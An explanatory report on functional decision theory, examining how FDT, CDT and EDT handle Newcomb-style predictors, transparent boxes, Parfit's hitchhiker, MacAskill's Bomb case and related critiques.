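The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor can forecast someone's choice without running her algorithm or holding any representation of it. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only where each player comes from. It fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English player. To be right 99% of the time, it needs players who are very true to type, such as these 2,000:

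| | Took only box B | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| English | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |

Within each nationality, people who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one. An FDT agent who knows the predictor's method draws an arrow from her nationality to the forecast and another from her decision function F to her act. She draws no arrow from F to the forecast, because nothing in the predictor computes F. The contents of Box B are therefore the same whichever output of F she considers, so she takes both boxes. An EDT agent who knows the method and her own nationality also takes both. One reader commented on MacAskill's critique that an English player cannot get the million, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000.

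In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing green is the player's favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick the box up. He again thinks nothing here resembles the player's algorithm, so she should take both boxes according to FDT.

This example is less clear than the one about nationality, because the predictor has to know something about how the player decides. If the colour influences her choice by bypassing her reasoning, the predictor knows only a fact about her body. But if she weighs the pleasure of owning a green box along with the money, the predictor has worked out what her decision function returns when one box is green, which amounts to a very small model of her. In that case, if she would have resisted the paint, the predictor would have expected it, so an FDT agent would have a reason to resist.

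### An Omega that counts earlier choices

A predictor might also use the agent's past choices. For example, Omega could watch her play 100 games and count how many times she took only box B. Without using a model of her, it would then predict one-boxing if the count was more than 50, and two-boxing otherwise.

An FDT agent one-boxes against this Omega if she has used the same decision function, F, throughout and treats every game alike. F produced her earlier choices, those choices caused the tally, and the tally caused the forecast. When she imagines F returning two-boxing, she imagines it doing so in the earlier games as well, which leaves box B empty and gives her $1,000. If F returns one-boxing, the tally is 100 out of 100 and she gets $1,000,000. This reasoning doesn't require backward causation, because F determines both her past choices and her present one, and everything that follows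 from them is ordinary cause and effect.

A CDT agent has a causal reason to one-box in earlier games, because each choice counts towards later forecasts. In her last game she takes both boxes, since she can no longer change the tally. An EDT agent who remembers her 100 choices can work out what Omega forecast, so her present choice gives her no further evidence about what is in box B, and she also takes both.

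An agent who knows the method can do better than one-boxing every time. If she takes only box B in just over half of her games and both boxes in the rest, Omega always forecasts one-boxing and always fills box B. She gets $1,000,000 when she takes one box and $1,001,000 when she takes both. If *x* is the share of games in which she takes both, her average is

$1,000,000 + $1,000*x*.

Since *x* must stay below one half, the average can approach $1,000,500 but not reach it. If Omega looks only at the latest 100 games, she has to one-box in 51 of every 100, and her best average is $1,000,490.

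To do this, she must be able to tell the games apart, for example by their number, because a function always returns the same output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT, agents choose between policies, which are rules that assign an action to each possible observation. With a policy, she can take one box in some games and both in others.

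The same freedom weakens the case for one-boxing in any single game. Suppose her policy is to one-box in the first 100 games and take both boxes in the 101st. If her decision function treats the 101st game as a separate input, changing its output there doesn't change her earlier choices, so FDT gives the same advice as CDT. An agent who adopted FDT last week has a similar problem, because a different decision function produced most of the choices in her tally.

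The trick also makes Omega unreliable, because Omega predicts one-boxing every time and is right only about half the time. If an Omega that only counts past choices has been right 99% of the time, its players must have nearly always repeated their past choices.

### A predictor that simulates the agent

The last predictor runs a copy of the agent's reasoning on a description of the two boxes and uses the copy's answer as its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares work through this case, in which F has arrows to both the forecast and the act, so the FDT agent takes one box.

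Varying her choice by game number won't help her here, because the predictor can give the copy the same number. A careful predictor also gives the copy no clue that it is a copy. If she could tell, her best policy would be to one-box in the simulation and take both boxes in reality, which would beat the predictor and earn her $1,001,000.

| Method | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
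| Tally of 100 earlier games | Two-box | Two-box, if she remembers the tally | One-box, if she treats the games alike |
| Simulation | Two-box | One-box | One-box |

The table assumes that the agent knows the method and is playing her last game.

### Does FDT two-box too often?

MacAskill argues that the vast majority of ways to predict an agent's behaviour involve neither running her algorithm nor representing it. FDT would treat most such predictions as mere statistical correlations and recommend two-boxing. Yet the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT.

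MacAskill considers two replies that a defender of FDT could make. The first is that FDT might require only that the predictor run an algorithm similar to the player's, but a predictor that knows only the player's nationality does not do that either. The second is that the forecast might subjunctively depend on the player's decision anyway. MacAskill answers that nobody can assess this claim without an account of the conditionals involved, and that until one exists FDT is a "promissory note" rather than a new decision theory.

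Many of FDT's defenders accept two-boxing in these cases. One of them, who edited the paper by Soares and Levinstein, wrote in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the agent should one-box if the predictor uses features she can control by deciding to one-box, and take both boxes if it uses features like nationality. Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, proposed distinguishing evidential Newcomb problems, in which the act is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on the agent's function. FDT is meant to one-box only in functional ones. Demski still shares the worry that FDT two-boxes more often than one would like.

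MacAskill answers that this concession makes FDT much less appealing, because the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. But in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, says that Yudkowsky and Soares start from a different idea, that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. By that standard, two-boxing against the nationality predictor is not a problem for FDT, since players cannot become Scottish by giving up $1,000. The original story doesn't say how the predictor works, and people who feel drawn to one-boxing in it may also be imagining a predictor that has studied them closely. If so, their intuition does depend on the method of prediction.

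The other reply is that the agent's function may be present even when the predictor doesn't contain it. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why a particular Scot two-boxes. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, the rest of that 10% might well have one-boxed too, which would have changed the predictor's statistics about Scots.

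Whether this matters depends on how evenly the Scots are divided. Suppose the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots do. If 90% of them one-box for reasons unrelated to the fairy tale, changing the other 10% cannot alter the forecast, and the FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose 55% two-box, including the 10% who share her reasoning. If that 10% had one-boxed instead, 55% of Scots would have been one-boxers and the predictor would have filled her box. She should then one-box, for much the same reason as against the Omega that counts, except that other people's choices take the place of her own earlier ones.

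With this reply, FDT recommends one-boxing more often, but its recommendations are harder to work out. A Scot would have to know who shares her reasoning, how closely, and whether the predictor's statistics include those people, and she can't learn any of this from the predictor's record.

### Changing the agent's source code

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of two systems that compute the same function. A defender of FDT worried that this leaves out predictors that learn from the agent's past behaviour, and offered another definition. Under this definition, a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that one could not break by choosing her source code, the program that produces her choices.

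Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and a predictor bases its forecasts on eye colour. If someone gave a brown-eyed agent a program that two-boxes, her eyes would stay brown and the predictor would wrongly forecast that she one-boxes. Choosing her program breaks the correlation between her eye colour and her choice, and leaves the forecast unchanged. If the predictor simulates her program instead, changing the program changes the forecast too.

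The older definition also covers predictors that learn from past behaviour. An Omega that tallies the agent's past choices doesn't compute her function, but she computed it herself in every earlier game, and those games caused the tally. Under both definitions, the forecast therefore depends on the agent treating all games alike.

The two definitions give different answers when she is free to vary her strategy. A program that one-boxes in 51 games out of 100 breaks the match between her choices and Omega's forecasts, so the forecasts do not depend on her under the source-code definition. They do under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because her function still produced every entry in the tally. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition describes the situation better, because she can exploit Omega only if her policy determines what the tally will be.

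The source-code definition has the advantage of suggesting an experiment, in which an experimenter changes an agent's program before the predictor examines her and sees whether the forecast changes too. Sjölander similarly suggests changing people's decision theory through education. The experiment also avoids the question of what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, because the experimenter actually replaces one program with another.

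But like Sjölander's intervention, this experiment measures only a causal effect on a later forecast, which a two-boxer can accept. The definition also involves someone choosing the agent's source code, whereas a person facing the boxes already has hers. The definition's proponent replied that people can adopt new habits of thought, but habits she adopts after the prediction cannot influence it.

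Whether the choice and the forecast are correlated also depends on which changes to the agent's source code count. A predictor might look up which decision theory each player professes and forecast one-boxing for anyone who professes FDT. If an experimenter turns an FDT agent into a CDT agent, the choice and the forecast change together. If the experimenter instead gives the agent a program that professes FDT but takes both boxes, only the choice changes.

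An FDT agent who understands this predictor should take both boxes, since the forecast depends on her label and not on what her function returns. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) has a harsher example, in which a government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right view, so believing in FDT would obviously leave people worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is appropriate to call such problems unfair, because people in them are punished for how they decide rather than what they decide. They deny that Newcomb's problem is unfair in this way, since the predictor in their version responds only to a forecast of the choice.

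### Sharp jumps

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, when no such line exists in the world. Suppose that some physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. No predictor is involved, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the process works through another agent, who inspects it, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts money in that person's box B. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that the involvement of another agent should matter so much. He also asks what FDT would recommend if this agent only half understood what she was doing.

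FDT's advice doesn't have to change here. The commenter who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper pointed out that in the simplest graph of the story, the physical process lies upstream of the decision. Like the predictor who reads passports, a predictor who only reads this process makes a forecast that doesn't depend on F, so the FDT agent takes both boxes in either version.

MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. He imagines a long series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. At some point in the series, an agent following FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

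Several commenters replied that sudden switches are normal in decision theory. Someone choosing between two hotels will change her mind at some point if the price of one rises imperceptibly. Someone considering insurance will buy it once the risk is high enough. EDT and CDT agents likewise switch whenever one option's expected value overtakes the other's.

In the hotel example, however, the rooms are almost equally good value when the traveller switches, so little is at stake. If dependence is all or nothing, the FDT agent's values change abruptly along with her choice. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing goes from looking $1,000 worse to her than two-boxing to looking $979,000 better. The hotel and insurance examples do not explain this $980,000 jump.

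A defender could say that dependence comes in degrees. As the process becomes more like a model of the agent, F's influence on the forecast could grow gradually from zero, and FDT would switch to one-boxing once that influence raised the chance of a full box by more than one in a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that dependence is weaker when a model is imperfect, but this covers only processes that are already models. They do not say how much a process halfway between a lesion and a model depends on F. The jump also disappears if the agent is unsure whether the process is a model of her.

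### When the agent does not know the method

One commenter on MacAskill's critique imagined an agent who assigns some probability to facing a smoking lesion problem and the rest to facing a Newcomb problem. Her best choice changes at some value of that probability. The following calculation, which is original to this report, gives that value for an FDT agent who has seen the predictor's record but not its method.

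Let *m* be her credence that the forecast tracks her decision function, and *p* the accuracy of the forecast if it does. If it does not track her function, she gives box B the same chance *q* of being full whatever she chooses. Write M for the prize in box B and T for the thousand in box A. Then:

- One-boxing is worth *mp*M + (1 − *m*)*q*M.
- Two-boxing is worth *m*(1 − *p*)M + (1 − *m*)*q*M + T.

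The terms with *q* cancel, so if *p* is above one half, one-boxing is better when

*m* > T / ((2*p* − 1)M).

With the standard prizes and *p* = 0.99, the threshold is 1,000/(0.98 × 1,000,000), or about 0.001. It rises as the prize shrinks or the predictor gets worse:

| Possible prize in box B | Threshold if *p* = 0.99 | Threshold if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| $100,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
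| $10,000 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

An FDT agent who is 5% confident that a 99% accurate forecast tracks her decision function should therefore give up the $1,000 for a possible $1,000,000 but not for a possible $10,000. Near the threshold, the two options are worth almost the same to her, so there is no longer an abrupt change in value.

The calculation also weakens MacAskill's complaint that FDT two-boxes in most Newcomb problems. The usual story doesn't mention the predictor's method, and with the usual prizes an FDT agent would take both boxes only if she were about 99.9% sure that the predictor relies on something like nationality. The complaint still applies when the agent knows that the predictor uses such a method, or when the prizes are closer in value.

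A detailed record can help her estimate *m*. If the predictor correctly forecast that certain Scots would two-box, it was not using nationality alone. She can test for other crude methods by checking whether it also correctly predicted the choices of people who didn't fit the pattern. These tests cannot rule out that the predictor uses a trait she hasn't thought of, but for the million she only needs to keep her credence in tracking above one in a thousand.

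The threshold is close to the one for a CDT agent who suspects that her choice causes the contents of box B, but here the uncertainty is about whether the forecast tracks the agent's decision function. A CDT agent can be certain that it does and still take both boxes, because this tracking does not make her choice a cause of what is in the box.

The calculation does not establish that there is a fact about whether a forecast tracks a function, and *m* combines two kinds of doubt. The agent may not know what is inside the predictor, which she could settle by opening it, and she may not know whether its contents count as tracking. Someone who had examined every part of a process halfway along MacAskill's series could still put *m* at one half. MacAskill believes that no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. If he is right, her remaining doubt is not about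 any fact, and it is unclear why she should bet on it.

### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, called pragmatic FDT, tries to get by without such a fact. It gives up on defining when two algorithms are really the same and tells the agent to act on equivalences that she can find and check. She goes through four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects from it.
2. She looks for parts of the world that are probably equivalent to her own decision process.
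3. For each one, she finds the policy that would serve her best if the other process followed it too, weighting the result by the probability that the equivalence holds. For the remaining probability, she assumes that the world ignores her choice, as CDT does.
4. She adopts the best such policy if it beats the CDT act, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

Two processes count as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. If *f* and *g* are the functions and φ is the relabelling, then *g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)) for every relevant input *x*. A simulation that answers in French is equivalent to an agent who gives the same answers in English, where φ translates English into French. The match may also be partial. Two negotiators might be equivalent only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough if no other offer matters.

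The agent checks for equivalence with the methods people already use to tell whether two programs do the same job. Equivalence is easy to establish when the other program is an exact copy of her own, but programs with different code may also give the same answers, as different sorting methods do. When she cannot see inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its answer differs from hers. If she searches honestly and finds none, she provisionally treats the two as equivalent over the range she tested.

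For the predictors above, this proposal gives much the same advice as FDT. An agent cannot find an equivalence between her policy and her nationality, so she takes both boxes against a predictor that uses nationality. She one-boxes against a simulator. If she becomes clever enough to detect that she is in a simulation, she one-boxes there and takes both boxes in reality. The advice switches twice, first as the predictor becomes more sophisticated and then as the agent does. Under the proposal, both switches are acceptable because what she can exploit changes each time.

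Its advice about a perceptive human predictor is less convincing. On this proposal, the agent's decision process has a real connection to such a person's hunches, but she should usually take both boxes because hunches are unreliable. But under the proposal's own weighting rule, even a weak connection is valuable. If the hunches track her decision with 60% accuracy, one-boxing for the million is worth $199,000 more than two-boxing. Taking both boxes makes sense only if she is nearly certain that the person is reading something other than her decision, such as her general manner.

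Telling her to look for equivalences that are probably true creates a similar tension. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, acting on an equivalence that has only a 1% probability is worth $8,800 more in expectation than taking both boxes. If she ignores it because it is improbable, she gives up an expected gain that she would have pursued under the weighting in step 3.

The proposal also recommends randomised trials to test whether a predictor with a good record is relying on a superficial correlation, such as one with a gene. The experimenter would have to intervene before the forecast, for example by training randomly chosen people to one-box. If the training changes the predictor's forecasts, the predictor isn't relying on their genes or nationality. But it might be detecting a visible effect of the training, such as a more relaxed expression, without computing anything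 like their decision function.

Under pragmatic FDT, an agent who finds no equivalence she can use falls back on CDT. This gives her a way to choose when the predictor's workings are hidden, but whether she should one-box then depends partly on how good she is at finding equivalences. Two agents with the same evidence about the same predictor may therefore rightly make different choices, which is another accepted consequence of the proposal.

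## Boxes whose contents the agent can see

Suppose now that box B has glass walls. The agent can see whether it holds the million, and so knows what the predictor forecast, before she decides whether to take the thousand as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the transparent Newcomb problem and credit it to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Their predictor is again right 99% of the time. She puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. She ignores what the agent would do on seeing box B empty. Gibbard and Harper described an earlier version in 1978, in which the subject learns what the opaque box holds before deciding whether to take the thousand.

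Yudkowsky and Soares concede that on the most common view, a rational agent who sees two full boxes takes both. CDT and EDT agents take both. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, even though she can see that the million is there.

The case for leaving it looks strong from a point in time before the prediction. An agent who would leave the thousand finds the million 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time she finds box B empty and takes the $1,000. On average she gets

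0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent who would take both finds the million only when the predictor errs, so she gets

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both glass boxes give a different answer to a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay when she reaches the city?

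Once in the city, an FDT agent pays the driver, but CDT and EDT agents don't. A CDT agent has nothing more to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would see losing $1,000 as bad news. Both can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to leaving the thousand in the transparent Newcomb problem. The payoffs support this claim if being left in the desert counts as zero and anyone who sees an empty box B takes the thousand.

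| | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the ride or the million, gives up $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gets the ride or the million, keeps $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Gets neither | $0 | $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,000 higher than the one beside it, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change how the acts compare. In both problems, at 99% accuracy, being someone who gives up the $1,000 is worth $979,010 more than being someone who keeps it.

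Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people answer Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem differently because the first makes them picture dying in the desert, while the second makes them picture the money left in the box. They add that a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life, which gives that story a moral side. They conclude that nobody should put much faith in intuitions that shift with the framing, including the intuition for taking both boxes.

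The moral difference can also be used against them. Most people think you should keep a promise to someone who rescued you, whether or not your rescuer could tell that you meant it. Even a CDT agent pays if she minds breaking her word more than losing $1,000, because the broken promise is an effect of her act. The intuition that she should pay may therefore have little to do with prediction. A fairer test would remove the promise and the gratitude, for example by having a machine read the traveller's intentions from a distance and a stranger collect the money. It is much less obvious that she should pay in that case.

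### After she has seen the million

Once the agent has seen the million, her probability that box B is full is 1, whether she conditions on taking one box or both. An EDT agent therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does. Seeing the million screens off her act from the contents of the box, much as knowledge of her own reasons does in Eells's defence of two-boxing. Here, though, the screening off requires no assumption about how well she knows herself.

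This is consistent with the predictor's record, and the agent can still believe that 99% of the forecasts match the choices. But she now learns from her choice only whether the predictor was right about her. The forecast was correct if she leaves the thousand and wrong if she takes it, and she loses no money if it was wrong.

A player can also use the correlation to predict her own choice. Suppose half of all players would leave the $1,000 if they saw both boxes full. The predictor fills box B for 99% of them and for 1% of the others, so 99% of the players who see both boxes full leave the $1,000. A player who had no idea what she would do should therefore expect to leave the $1,000 once she sees the million, but this forecast gives her no reason to do so.

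An FDT agent instead treats "both boxes full" as an input to her decision function and asks what would happen if the function returned each answer. If it returned "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty, so she would not be seeing two full boxes. She therefore still values leaving the thousand at $990,010 and taking it at $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she must imagine box B empty while seeing that it is full, but they think this is no stranger than a CDT agent imagining that a reliable predictor suddenly fails.

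Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to some of the ways they put this. Suppose the right-hand box is an ordinary box, and you can see that it is empty. He says that, by the normal rules of English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. Following Terry Horgan, he allows that there may be another reading, called a backtracking reading, if the predictor is very reliable. On that reading, we first suppose that you take the box and then revise the past to fit, so you would get a million. But the usual reading is still available, and he thinks it is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

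An agent who sees the million can still believe that the box would have been empty if her decision function had been different. But that belief is now only about the past, and she doesn't expect to find the box empty if she reaches for both boxes. She needs a further reason to let the belief guide her choice.

### Binding herself in advance

One proposed reason to leave the thousand is that CDT and EDT agents would precommit to leaving it if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to predictably behave as if you had.

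A two-boxer can answer, as in the ordinary problem, that a commitment helps to cause the prediction only if it is made beforehand. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that it may be rational to bind yourself in advance to taking one box, and rational to take both if you didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unacceptable because they expect a correct theory of rational choice to recommend its own use, and CDT would recommend that an agent stop using it in future problems of this kind.

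The reasoning behind precommitment seems to be widespread. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned like EDT agents. They argued instead that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the box contains a million. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this argument also supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. Schwarz finds the argument most convincing when the agent knows in advance what she will face.

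*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* turns this into a proposal that readers commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this pays the driver when she reaches the city, even though she thinks it makes no sense to pay. The author calls the study of what such a commitment covers "commitment theory", and suggests that it is about how to make our future selves act irrationally, while decision theory is about which choices are rational.

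This version avoids the hardest part of FDT, since it doesn't require logical correlation. The agent's earlier commitment causes the driver's forecast in the ordinary way, so a CDT agent could make the commitment too. But the commitment helps only people who made it in time. If someone first thinks about commitment while looking at two full boxes, the proposal gives her no reason to leave the thousand. The author thinks this hardly ever matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the difference.

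### Refusing to look

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent breaks this rule in the transparent Newcomb problem, because she would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what she will do blindfolded, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, she expects $11,000. The blindfold, which only hides a true fact, is therefore worth up to $979,000 to an EDT agent and nothing to an FDT agent.

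Awkwardly, an EDT agent leaves the thousand when she can't see into box B, but knows that she would take it whatever she learned about the contents. Schwarz describes an argument for two-boxing in the ordinary problem that relies on this. In this argument, a friend has looked inside the opaque box. You know that you would rationally prefer to take both boxes if you had your friend's information, so you should take both without waiting for it. An FDT agent can resist the argument, because she would leave the thousand if she learned that box B was full.

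This is a weak argument for leaving the thousand, however. It has no force against a CDT agent, who takes both boxes with or without a blindfold and wouldn't pay for one. The general rule is also doubtful. I. J. Good offered a proof in 1967 that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one, but Schwarz calls that conclusion "clearly false". Information can hurt even a sensible person when other people respond to her having it. Someone who learns a secret may become a target for those who want to keep it, and it would be strange to blame that on how she makes decisions. The predictor behind the glass boxes likewise responds to what the agent would do after looking.

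### Which agents end up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares say these arguments get their force from a simpler argument about results, which is that FDT agents almost always find the million and the others almost never do. They add that many people who meant to keep the $1,000 have died in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Of two agents both looking at a million dollars, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. The FDT agent does better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million. He agrees that this is worth counting for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but he doesn't agree that someone already looking at the million should choose on that basis.

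Both figures are correct. The $990,010 is the average return from a way of responding to full boxes, while the extra $1,000 is the gain from an act performed in front of them. Anyone who already thinks that an act is good because it is part of the best way of responding will leave the thousand. Someone who denies this also accepts both figures, so they give her no reason to change her mind.

### Whether she might be the simulation

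Another argument for leaving the thousand relies on CDT's own standards. Suppose the predictor predicts by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one. Then an agent who sees two full boxes cannot be sure whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares about the real person's money. If she is the simulation, leaving the thousand gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. A CDT agent should leave the thousand if

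*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

which holds whenever *s* is greater than 1/1,001. With one simulation and one real person, her credence ought to be far above that.

On this argument, an agent who sees a million in the box can't be certain that the real box contains it, although the problem seemed to make her certain. She might be in the predictor's simulation, which runs before the predictor has filled any box, and the million she sees would then be part of the simulation. Because she is uncertain about the real box, her act and its contents are correlated again.

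*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, raises two objections. He says he knows he is not a simulated algorithm because he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. He also points out that decision theory generally assumes self-interested agents, so if he were the algorithm, he would care about what happens to it and not about somebody else's boxes.

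A defender can reply to the point about consciousness that an accurate simulation will include the same step. It will process the sentence "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation" and then take both boxes, so the predictor will leave the real box empty. This shows that people who rely on that step tend to end up poor, but not that a conscious person who takes it is mistaken. The defender is therefore back to relying on the argument about results.

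Whether the objection about self-interest succeeds depends on what the agent cares about. Many people would want their original to be rich, and the calculation applies to them. The argument fails for an agent who cares only about herself, whether she is the original or the simulation. It also fails whenever the predictor uses notes, statistics or good judgment of character, because these methods don't create anyone who could wonder whether she is real.

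### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill offers a case he calls Bomb, in which an agent who follows FDT's advice for visible boxes loses their life instead of $1,000. It is the best known of his objections, which also include the complaints about Scottish players and sharp jumps.

There are two open boxes, Left and Right, and the agent must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor's failure rate is 1 in 10²⁴. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life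 ahead of her, and will never be predicted again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing that she will burn. If her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100.

The sums behind this are easy to reconstruct. Let *L* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Someone who would take Left in this situation loses *L* once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing. Someone who would take Right nearly always pays $100. Going Left is the better policy if

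*L* / 10²⁴ < $100,

that is, if *L* is less than $10²⁶. For a person who puts *L* at $10 million, the risk costs a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar. Only someone who thinks that no sum of money could make up for any chance of burning, however small, would get a different answer.

This assumes that the simulation saw a bomb, but MacAskill doesn't say what it saw. If the predictor showed the simulation an empty Left box, an FDT agent can adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor leaves the box empty except in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor errs, and in that case the agent takes Right, pays $100 and lives. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* rules out this solution by stating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. It also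 gives Left a glass front and replaces the $100 with hours spent cleaning up glitter. The rest of the discussion assumes that the simulation did see the bomb.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill draws a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, from the case. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need expected utility theory, because she has no uncertainty to average over. He thinks every plausible decision theory should respect this principle, which FDT violates.

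One could object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to everything in her evidence, which may include the presence of the bomb. He adds that if she is never quite certain of anything, we can state a similar principle in terms of near certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that, in the earlier cases, the agent should take both glass boxes and, if she cares only about money and survival, should not pay the driver. People who think that the hitchhiker should pay on grounds of prediction alone therefore have to reject the principle even without considering the bomb case.

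Schwarz makes a similar criticism using a case of blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are sure that nothing like this will happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

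Yudkowsky and Soares knew that their theory had this consequence. In their own example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish information costing the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. An agent who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while an agent who would pay loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and even though she knows that the blackmailer made a mistake about her. She would pay if the error rate were above one in a thousand. (Their figure for a rate at which she pays, 0.011%, is too low. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

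Defenders of FDT argue that an agent should refuse to pay blackmail because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses. They add that FDT agents consider whether acting differently would have changed what they observed. A person who finds Guaranteed Payoffs obvious will say that this changes the subject from what to do to what sort of person to be. Schwarz thinks we can have the benefits without FDT. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers who can predict her will leave her alone. But given her pride, refusing gets her something she wants, whereas the agent in Bomb gets nothing she wants by taking Left.

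The simulation argument is also less help here than with the million. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be any of the people, simulated or real, who see the bomb. If she expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real person see it, so she has an even chance of being real. Taking Left would then risk her life to save someone else $100. If she expects to take Left, the simulation sees the bomb but the real person sees it only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she can be nearly certain that she is the simulation and that Left will do her no harm. The argument therefore supports whichever choice she already expects to make. With the transparent boxes, by the same reasoning, her credence that she is the simulation is about 0.50 if she expects to leave the thousand and 0.99 if she expects to take it. Both are far above 1/1,001, so she should leave it in either case.

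### The dispute in 2026

The essay by Bentham's Bulldog also centres on Bomb. He argues that FDT is too vague to give advice and that the advice it is supposed to give is wrong. He says that FDT tells people to set themselves on fire for no benefit. Some FDT supporters have told him this wording is unfair, because the benefit comes from having an algorithm disposed to take Left. He replies that when the agent acts, she knows she will gain nothing from it.

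A defender could object that the same reasoning would require everyone to take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, since the contents of the opaque box are also fixed at the time of the act. But the cases are not quite parallel, because the essay's argument also uses what the agent knows, and an agent in front of an opaque box doesn't know what is in it. An EDT agent can one-box there and still take Right in Bomb.

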